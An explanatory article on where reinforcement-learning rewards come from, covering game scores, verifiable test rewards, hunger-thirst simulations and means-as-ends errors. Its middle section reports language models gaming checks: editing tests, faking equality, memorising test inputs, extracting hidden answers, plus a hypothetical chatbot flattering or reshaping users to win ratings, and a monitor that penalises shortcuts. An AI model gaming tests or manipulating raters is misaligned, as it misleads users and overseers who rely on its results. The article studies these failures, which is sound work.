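# Specifying rewards for emotions and abstract goals, compared with rewards an environment supplies

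## What a reward is and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play board games and video games well, and companies use it to train chatbots. In each case, somebody had to decide what produces the reward.

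Specifying a reward is easy for a video game, since the game already keeps a score. It is much harder when a designer wants a program to make people happy, give good advice or act in humanity's interest. No instrument can measure happiness as directly as a program can read a score from a game's memory, and people who all want good advice still disagree about which advice is good. Designers have tried using people's ratings, readings of faces and heartbeats, simulated users, and goals written in ordinary language. Some researchers instead compute the reward from the learner's own condition, such as its hunger or surprise. People call many of these rewards "internal", but they mean several different things by it.

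### States, actions and returns

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which describes the situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is always a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that calculates that number from what happened. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training changes the policy and, in the simple case, does not change the reward function.

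The agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent in a game can take a coin worth 4 points on the first step, which ends the game, or walk three steps to a chest worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the coin's return is 4 and the chest's is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the better policy is to skip the coin. With γ = 0.5, the chest's return falls to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so taking the coin is better. We can also calculate returns backwards from the chest, because the return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after. With γ = 0.9, this gives 10, then 9, then 8.1. When outcomes depend on chance,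 the agent maximises the return it can expect on average.

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) points out that reinforcement learning theory takes the reward signal as given, without specifying where it comes from. A well-posed problem needs only some bounded function from states (or from states and actions) to numbers, and the same learning algorithm runs on any such function. He regards this as a strength because it let the theory advance without assumptions about special cases. But the theory doesn't help a designer choose a function that represents "the user is happy". Whether every goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards is a separate dispute.

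### Where the agent ends

In Sutton and Barto's formulation, which the field treats as standard, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The environment therefore includes a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and eyes, although common sense would put the border at the robot's casing or the animal's skin. It also includes the reward. An animal's brain presumably computes reward inside the body, but the formalism treats it as external because the reward defines the task. If an agent could set its reward at will, it would set it as high as possible and have nothing left to learn.

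The border between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve one.

In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek divide the environment into an external and an internal part. Events in the external environment produce sensations, which pass into the internal environment, where such things as blood sugar, body temperature and memories are found. A component of the internal environment called the critic turns all of this into a reward signal. The agent is only the part that learns from that signal. It sends decisions back to the internal environment, and the body carries them out as actions. A pat on the head, for example, is a stimulus from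 which the critic generates reward. Barto adds that the reward from drinking depends on both the water and the thirst, and that recalling a memory may trigger a reward without any outside event. Barto and Şimşek conclude that in this model "all reward is intrinsic".

*Where does value come from?*, by the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, describes a problem with applying reinforcement learning theory to animals. The theory assumes that the environment supplies rewards, but in nature no outside party issues them. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". A program learning the video game Ms. Pac-Man gets each change in the score through a dedicated channel, which a human player does not have. Outside games, there is no score to pass on. An apple has a taste and an embrace has warmth, but these are sensations like any others, and the animal has to infer what they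 are worth. A common explanation is that evolution built the reward function, and Juechems and Summerfield grant that this works for basic drives such as hunger and fatigue.

Juechems and Summerfield doubt, though, that the control rule covers everything that affects value. Hunger may count as part of the environment, but they find it harder to describe moods and moral attitudes as properties of an external environment. Yet these also affect value, since a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam or to a committed vegetarian. Taken strictly, the rule still holds, because nobody can drop a mood or a conviction at will, so both fall outside the agent. Barto accepts this, and also allows a robot's memories, beliefs and even its current policy to influence its reward. The stronger objection is that once "the environment" includes a person's convictions, saying that reward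 comes from the environment no longer explains how a conviction becomes a number, which the designer needs to know.

They also object that a learning program cannot store or spend the points it earns in a game. Food stays in the body and wages stay in the bank, where they change what the animal or person can do next and how much they need the next reward. Anyone designing a reward to work like an animal's has to account for these stores.

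### Three meanings of "internal"

People clearly have some distinction in mind when they contrast a game score with curiosity, but the word "intrinsic" can't mark it if all reward is intrinsic in Barto and Şimşek's sense.

Rewards are sometimes distinguished by where they come from. An *environment-supplied reward* comes from the task's own rules or outcomes, such as a game score or a software test that passes. An *agent-generated reward* comes from the agent's own state, such as a hunger variable, the error in its latest prediction or its confidence in an answer. Here "agent" has its everyday meaning, the whole robot, simulated animal or program. Under the strict control rule, both kinds would count as external.

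Psychologists use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently, to describe whether a person does an activity for its own sake. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfactions and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separable outcome. The same activity can be motivated either way. For example, *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on Deci's 1971 experiments, notes that people can read the same book out of interest or for a prize. Extrinsic motivation does not require outside pressure. A student who does homework because she thinks it valuable for her career is extrinsically motivated, as is one who does it for fear of his parents. Ryan and Deci also describe people who act to avoid guilt or to keep up their self-esteem. Their motive is entirely internal but still extrinsic, because the act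 serves a further end. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, kept the distinction and gave much of their attention to extrinsic motives that people have made their own.

Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by giving people a task, with or without a reward, and then telling them the task is over. They leave each person alone with the task and some distractions, and record how long the person spends on the task unprompted. Ryan and Deci report a meta-analysis in which virtually every kind of expected, tangible reward for performing a task reduced intrinsic motivation, though they acknowledge that the issue has been hotly debated.

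Machine learning borrowed the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" from psychology but needed a new definition, because its formalism does not represent enjoyment. Barto and Şimşek call a reward function extrinsic if its designer wrote it for one particular problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching lifts, and intrinsic if the designer wrote it to help the agent learn a wide class of problems. A reward for surprise is the standard example of an intrinsic reward. In the psychology experiments, a prize can reduce people's interest in the activity itself. Barto and Şimşek warn of the opposite effect in a learning program, where adding the two rewards together changes the problem being solved and the agent may pursue novelty at the expense of the task. One remedy they suggest is to make the intrinsic reward fade with time.

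Barto later stopped drawing a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. He argues that even curiosity depends partly on the outside objects and events that trigger it, though what the organism already knows determines how surprising they are. His 2012 chapter places rewards on a continuum according to how directly the behaviour they encourage affects an animal's evolutionary success, with eating near the extrinsic end and play near the intrinsic end. The older test is probably more useful for a machine, since somebody wrote the reward function and can usually say what it was for. Juechems and Summerfield observe that in most published systems intrinsic rewards only supplement a reward from the environment, so they only partly explain where reward comes from.

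Location and motive don't cover a designer's usual worry, which is whether anyone can observe the target and say what it is. An *unobserved target* is something the designer wants but no sensor reads directly, such as a person's happiness. An *ambiguous goal* is one stated in words that competent people would apply differently, such as "be helpful". Better instruments might help measure happiness, but they would not settle a disagreement between two people who know all the facts about a conversation and differ on whether the frank reply or the kind one was helpful.

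### Five cases

| Case | What produces the number | For its own sake, or for a particular problem? | Can anyone observe and define the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | The game's own program | For a particular problem | Yes, if the score is really what the designer wants |
| Hunger in a simulated animal | A variable in the simulated body | For one standing problem, staying alive | Yes, because a programmer defined the variable |
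| Curiosity | The agent's own prediction errors | For its own sake, or as near as a program comes to it | The errors, yes; the usefulness of what the agent learns, no |
| A user's happiness | Software that scores ratings, faces or messages | For a particular problem | Roughly definable, not directly observable |
| "Be helpful" | Human judges, or a model of their judgements | For a goal that spans many problems | People can observe the replies but disagree about the goal |

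Hunger and curiosity rewards both arise inside the agent but differ in almost every other way. The simulated animal eats to correct a deficit, so its reward is extrinsic in the psychologists' sense even though it is produced inside the body. The word "internal" is most misleading for the user's happiness, which is internal to the user but external to the agent. A reward meant to track that happiness comes from outside the agent and serves a purpose the designer chose, but it concerns a state only the user can access directly. "Be helpful" fits Barto and Şimşek's test badly. Like their intrinsic rewards, it covers a wide class of problems, but it specifies what counts as success in them, whereas a curiosity reward is meant to help the agent learn.

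The first row includes a condition because a score may itself be a stand-in for the goal. A player's score in a racing game is observable, but whether it measures good racing depends on how the game awards points.

### Stand-ins for the target

When designers cannot reward the target, they reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity they use in its place. Smiles can be a proxy for happiness, and captured pieces for good chess.

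A *reward model* is a learned proxy. People compare or rate a sample of outputs, developers fit a function that predicts those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for outputs that no person has judged. Training a policy against such a model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Inferring a reward function from human behaviour is also difficult because several functions may fit equally well. If a person always picks tea over coffee, rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee fit the choices, and so do rewards of 100 and 0. A function that gives every option the same reward also fits, since it makes every choice equally good. A reward function is *identifiable* when it is the only one that fits the available data.

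*Reward hacking* means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. A chess program that earns reward for each captured piece might learn to capture pieces but lose the game, even though the reward function works exactly as its author wrote it.

*Reward tampering* means getting high reward by changing the process that produces it. A program that overwrites the memory cell where a game stores its score is tampering. If a chatbot earns reward from a user's approval, the user's judgement is part of the process that computes the reward. A flattering reply that wins a high rating from an otherwise unchanged user is reward hacking, while a long run of conversations that makes the user easier to please is tampering. Sutton and Barto's rule places the user's judgement outside the agent because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, but a chatbot may still be able to change it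 gradually.

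## A boat race and software tests, where the environment computes the reward

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how DeepMind rewarded its Go program, AlphaGo, during training. The program received 0 on every move until the end, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Mathewson notes that Go's rule sets disagree in rare edge cases, so DeepMind still had to choose what counts as a win. Human players usually agree which stones are dead before they count, but a program that plays millions of games against itself needs a rule that works without agreement. DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive. Each player gets a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in a region that only their stones border, so a computer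 can score any game. Once DeepMind had chosen these rules, a program that won under them had done what its designers wanted, however strange its moves.

### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race, and most players would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on that score. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong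 way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

This is reward hacking, but the learning algorithm worked correctly. The people who chose the game wanted the boat to finish the race and left that goal out of the reward because they thought the score already covered it.

Some invented numbers show why the agent would circle. Suppose each target is worth 1 point. Racing passes two targets on each of ten steps and then ends, while circling in the lagoon hits three targets on each step and can go on for ever. With a discount rate of 0.9, the return from circling is 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while the return from racing is only about 13. A designer could add a bonus for crossing the line on the tenth step, when a point counts for 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The bonus would have to exceed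 about 44 points to make racing the better policy, which is more than twice the value of all the targets on the course. With a discount rate of 0.99, it would have to exceed about 307 points, so a bonus that fixes one agent's behaviour may be far too small for an agent that gives more weight to the distant future.

DeepMind (2020) calls the points for targets a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. To make it potential-based, a designer assigns each situation a number called the potential, such as the fraction of the course behind the boat. On each step the agent earns γ times the new potential minus the old one. It gains by moving forward and loses by moving back, so a full circle earns zero or slightly less. But potential-based shaping only preserves the best policy for some other reward. OpenAI's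 account mentions no other reward for the targets to supplement, so somebody would still have had to write one for finishing the race.

Designers use shaping because a reward that arrives only at the end gives an agent little to learn from. Mathewson describes how OpenAI trained agents to play the team video game Dota 2 on a weighted sum of signals that expert players had chosen. An agent rewarded only for winning and penalised for losing learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's developers rewarded a driving agent in the game Gran Turismo for its progress around the track, and found that it would follow a fast opponent and collect the reward without risking a collision. They added a reward for overtaking only after watching the agent drive.

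### Rewards from checked answers and passed tests

Companies now train language models in much the same way, but a program that checks the model's answers replaces the game. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For a maths problem, the program might compare the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs tests that call the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

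A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight, and the checker returns 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure, so no person needs to read them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes solutions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

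For larger jobs, developers can build the checks from the history of real software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops language models for the Chinese company Alibaba, does this. The team takes a change that programmers merged into a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the project to its earlier, broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. The model gets a description of the problem and receives the reward if its own fix passes the tests.

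In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that such checks are objective but narrow. A valid derivation and a lucky guess with made-up steps earn the same reward if they end in the same answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for code, which may pass the available tests and still fail on inputs they omit.

### How models exploit tests

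Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured exploitation with tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took bugs in real projects from SWE-bench and self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One altered test, for example, required a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others created a value that counted as equal to any text, or made a function count its calls and answer differently the second time.

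On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues made their instructions stricter. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the apparent cheating there may reflect confusion about what the user wanted. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the 76% and 54% results, which came under strict instructions.

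Longer jobs leave more room for code to pass the tests without working. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as the separate commands of a database. Hidden tests combined those features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Among the worst runs, at the 90th percentile, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

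Much of that gap probably comes from bad engineering rather than deliberate cheating, since a database whose commands work separately but fail together also produces a gap. This may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks. A capable model can pass SpecBench's hidden tests by building the program properly, but any model has to cheat to pass ImpossibleBench's tests.

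Both studies examined finished models, so neither can show whether rewarding test passes caused the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied training directly, using a number puzzle in which researchers can check whether a solution that passes the tests is also mathematically correct. Reinforcement learning amplified cheating that models had learned from earlier training on example solutions, and the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems.

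The Qwen Team studied the same problem in realistic software tasks, where agents could sometimes earn the reward by finding the original fix online or tampering with the tests. The team compared training on test results alone with training that also used a monitor, which inspected the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, 28.57% of attempts passed with a flagged shortcut and 40.22% passed cleanly without the monitor. With it, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The total pass rate was therefore 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. But "cleanly" means only that the monitor flagged nothing, so any shortcuts it missed would make the improvement look larger than it was.

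The best-controlled evidence is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python problems and preregistered the main analyses. Some runs used each problem's original tests, about three per problem, while others used roughly a hundred extra. The original tests rewarded some wrong programs every time they appeared, and such errors do not average out as random ones do. Yet after 400 training steps, the main model scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems when trained with the larger set of tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes.

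These findings are compatible with the Qwen Team's. Zhang's models wrote short functions and could benefit from a weak test mainly by making a mistake the test missed. The Qwen Team's agents could search for the answer, a strategy that training can reinforce. Zhang also limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs.

### The same problem in evaluation scores

Developers also use tests to evaluate finished models. These scores are not training rewards, but they depend on the same kind of automatic check. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The checks returned a result for each attempt, but people still had to decide whether to count passes the model got by cheating.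 In one task, it had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of the three figures robust.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a set of 500 that software engineers had already vetted. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the proportion in the full set may well be lower. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement,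 but withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

The Qwen Team builds its training tasks from GitHub material similar to that in SWE-bench, though the SWE-bench audit does not measure the quality of any training reward. If a training test rejects a correct solution, the model learns to avoid that solution. Accepting wrong solutions may do more harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* degraded an exact checker and found that damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with selection error when the checker was too lenient as when it was too strict.

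### How far better tests can help

An obvious response is to write better tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked existing tests by asking models to write fixes that would pass them without solving the problem. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing fix that behaved differently from the reference for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% with the same tests. A fix that behaves differently is not always wrong. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs stated in the problem description, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%, but the stronger model's was still higher. The tasks came from only two software projects, but the result supports the Qwen Team's view that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve.

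Repairing the tests is difficult too. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the reference fix. Wrong solutions have also reached training data. Rajan checked 873 attempts from a collection that developers had used to train an open coding model. The developers had kept each attempt because it passed its tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, though no person checked those judgements. One of the wrong fixes detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

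When the environment supplies the reward, a program can easily compute it for millions of attempts. It normally gives the same attempt the same score each time, and it needs no human rater who might get tired or respond to flattery. But the reward may not match the goal. In Go it does, because the rules define winning. Software, however, has to meet its users' needs, and tests cover only the needs that somebody anticipated and managed to write down as a check.

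## A simulated animal with hunger and thirst

A program outside the agent scored the games and coding tasks. A designer can also compute reward from variables in the agent's simulated body, such as its hunger. The designer wrote the body and can read every variable in it, but still has to decide how much relief from hunger is worth compared with relief from thirst, and the most obvious answers can work badly.

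### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took their approach from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce successfully, but an individual animal learns from hunger, pain and pleasure. Singh and colleagues therefore separate two quantities that designers often treat as one. The reward function supplies the numbers an agent learns from during its life. The *fitness function* scores that whole life, and the agent does not learn from the score.

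The best reward function is then the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness. To test a candidate, a researcher draws an environment at random, puts a new agent in it, lets the agent learn from the candidate reward for a lifetime, and scores that lifetime. The researcher repeats this in many environments and takes the average. A 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

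r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

F(h) is the fitness of one life history, h. Chance affects each life, so the inner average covers the histories that agent A might have when it learns from reward r in environment M. The outer average covers environments drawn from a distribution P. "Arg max" picks the reward function in the candidate set R that gives the highest average fitness. R includes the reward that copies fitness, so the chosen reward can never do worse than that one, but only an experiment can show whether it does better.

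### The hungry-thirsty grid

Singh, Lewis and Barto put their simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water. The researchers chose the two corners at random for each lifetime of 75,000 steps. On each step the agent can try to move one square, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each step, so the relief lasts about ten steps on average. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not raise it directly.

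The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After acting, the agent moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

Hunger and thirst combine in four ways, so a reward function for this agent consists of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 sets of numbers between −1 and 1, and this one gave the highest fitness:

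| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 on each step that it is also thirsty, although fitness ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward had a thirst penalty of this kind. The likely reason is delay. A trip to the water pays off only when the agent gets back to the food, and an agent that earns reward for eating alone has to learn the value of drinking through that whole chain of steps. With a penalty for thirst, a drink improves the reward at once. (The 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry looks odd, but the agent is so rarely without hunger that Singh and colleagues left those states out when they calculated the penalty.)

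Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. A drink spares the agent the penalty for about ten steps, so at 0.04 it is worth roughly 0.4 points, a little less than a meal. At 0.4 it would be worth about 4 points, and the agent would have much less reason to leave the water. Some reward functions in the search kept the agent free of thirst for far longer than the best one did, but the agent ate too rarely under them.

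The negative numbers also lead the agent to explore, because its estimates start near zero and an action it has tried while hungry soon looks worse than one it hasn't tried. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why rewards that were positive when the agent wasn't hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to find and open the boxes while they were still empty, which an observer might have called play. It could then start eating as soon as food appeared.

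### Why a limited agent may need a different goal

An agent with unlimited time and foresight would not need a penalty for thirst, because it would work out that water leads to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. Their agent is a bird that hunts for worms on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

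From some squares, the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it can plan only three steps ahead and is rewarded only for eating, it foresees no reward from those squares and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same state. This reward equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. Repeating an action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after ten earns 0.9, so the bird searches systematically.

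The extra reward helped most when the bird planned a moderate number of steps ahead. In some cases it matched or beat a bird that planned two steps further but earned reward only for eating. With eight or more steps of planning, the extra reward did not help.

Another version hid the worm until the bird reached its square. There was now no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan, but its model of the world didn't record which corridors it had already checked. When rewarded only for eating, the bird averaged fewer than one worm per 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. Moving randomly, it ate about 60 worms, and with the best combined reward it ate about 745. That reward gave almost seven times as much weight to untried actions as to eating, although the designer cared only about eating. An agent that could remember which corridors it had checked ate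 about 1,153.

Potential-based shaping, the safe kind of bonus from the boat race, could not have produced this improvement. It leaves the best policy unchanged, but Singh and colleagues point out that this guarantee is of limited use when the agent cannot find or carry out that policy. However, a reward that makes up for one agent's weaknesses may be a poor fit for a more capable agent, so the designer may have to choose a new reward whenever the agent improves.

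### Reward as relief

Trying thousands of reward functions takes many simulated lifetimes. A designer can instead derive the reward from the body's needs. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a bodily deficit creates a drive, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula. Each bodily variable has a *set point*, the level the body tries to maintain. The reward is the fall in the body's distance from its set points:

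reward = D_t − D_{t+1}

D_t is the distance at step t. Suppose the designer uses squared distance and the agent's energy is 6 units below its set point. A meal that narrows the gap from 6 to 3 gives a reward of 36 − 9 = 27, and a second meal of the same size gives 9 − 0 = 9. The same food therefore gives a smaller reward to an agent that has just eaten. Ordinary distance would give 3 for each meal.

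The choice of distance also determines whether one need affects the reward for meeting another. Suppose the agent is also 8 units short of water. With squared distance, the first meal still earns 27, because the squared shortfalls of food and water are added together. With straight-line distance, the meal earns 3 if the agent isn't thirsty but only about 1.5 if it is.

An agent might seem able to profit by starving itself before a large meal. It can't, because the reward is negative whenever the gap grows. Going from a gap of 3 to a gap of 6 costs 27, and with γ = 0.9 a meal on the next step wins back only 24.3. More generally, most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up, which leaves a return of:

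G_0 = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)

The agent cannot change its starting distance, D_0, so it maximises the return by staying close to the set points. If the designer rewarded meals but forgot to penalise growing hunger, the agent could earn more by getting hungrier before it ate. Two meals that each close a gap of 3 would earn 18 in total, while waiting and closing a single gap of 6 would earn 36.

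Real animals learn some of what is built into the formula. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full. While the lever produced no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. Once it produced food again, the full rats soon stopped. They had to taste the food while full to learn that they no longer wanted it.

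Animals also do much that relief from deficits does not explain. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues cite such findings against Hull's theory, and also note that animals eagerly eat food that meets no apparent bodily need.

### Rewards that mistake means for ends

Designers usually write rewards by hand and adjust them after watching the agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) asked reinforcement learning experts to do this for the hungry-thirsty task. The experts tended to set the reward for each situation by how good they thought it was. But the agent maximises the sum of these rewards over time, so rewards that rank the situations sensibly can still make the wrong behaviour score highest. Booth and colleagues also found that designers could overfit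 a reward to one learning algorithm, so it worked less well with another.

Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step without hunger, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Suppose also that food is five steps from the water and thirst returns exactly ten steps after a drink. An agent that walks from the water to the food and back earns 2.5 on the way out, 5 during five steps of eating, and −5 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty, for a total of 2.5 over 15 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 7.5 in the same time, so these rewards favor never eating, even though their ranking looks reasonable.

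Water is only a means in this task, but the reward treats it as worth having for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). They give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant might conclude that she enjoys vegetables and cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, she would be better off with a healthier ice cream.

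Marklund and colleagues show how much harm the mistake can do, using a model with only three states. The agent waits in a common state, worth 0, and has a small chance of leaving it on each step. It then enters an intermediate state, worth −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. After the goal, it goes back to waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. A designer who thinks of the intermediate state as progress might give it +1 instead of −1. The cycle would then earn about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state would earn 1 per step. An agent trained on that reward would stay there permanently, and its true score would be −1 per step, the lowest possible.

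A state's *value* is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, so a state can have high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward produces the worst outcome in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar problems wherever the agent can rarely revisit the best states but can easily return to a poor state that leads to them. They have not proved this for more complex environments, and they think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real ones.

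Learning the reward from people's choices does not remove the problem. The standard method assumes that people comparing two short stretches of behaviour count only the rewards within each stretch, but they may also consider where each one leads. If each stretch is a single step and people judge it partly by the value of the state it reaches, the method learns that value as if it were reward.

Penalizing thirst also rewards a means to the goal, yet it improved fitness in the grid. The search avoided harmful penalties because any agent that stayed by the water scored low on fitness. That check requires a measure of the real goal. Singh and colleagues had one because they had defined fitness themselves, but a designer who wants to make people happy does not.

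### Emotions and acquired wants

The best balance between needs can change during a lifetime. Some psychologists think emotions help adjust this balance by changing which goals take priority. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an agent on this idea in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*. They first trained a controller to pursue achievement, energy and safety under any set of weights. They then froze the controller and trained a second network to choose the weights from the current state, rewarding it for long-term survival. They did not program in rules such as "put energy first when the battery is low".

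In Liu and colleagues' simulated worlds, the learned weights did better on survival than the fixed or handwritten ones they tested. The agent could prioritize energy early on, then achievement once it could no longer recharge. The second network can only choose among behaviours the controller has already learned, so a poorly trained controller limits it. Liu and colleagues call the weights "emotional preferences", but they do not claim that the agent feels anything, and the weights don't track any person's emotions. As with the thirst penalty, an outer measure of success shapes what the agent pursues from moment to moment.

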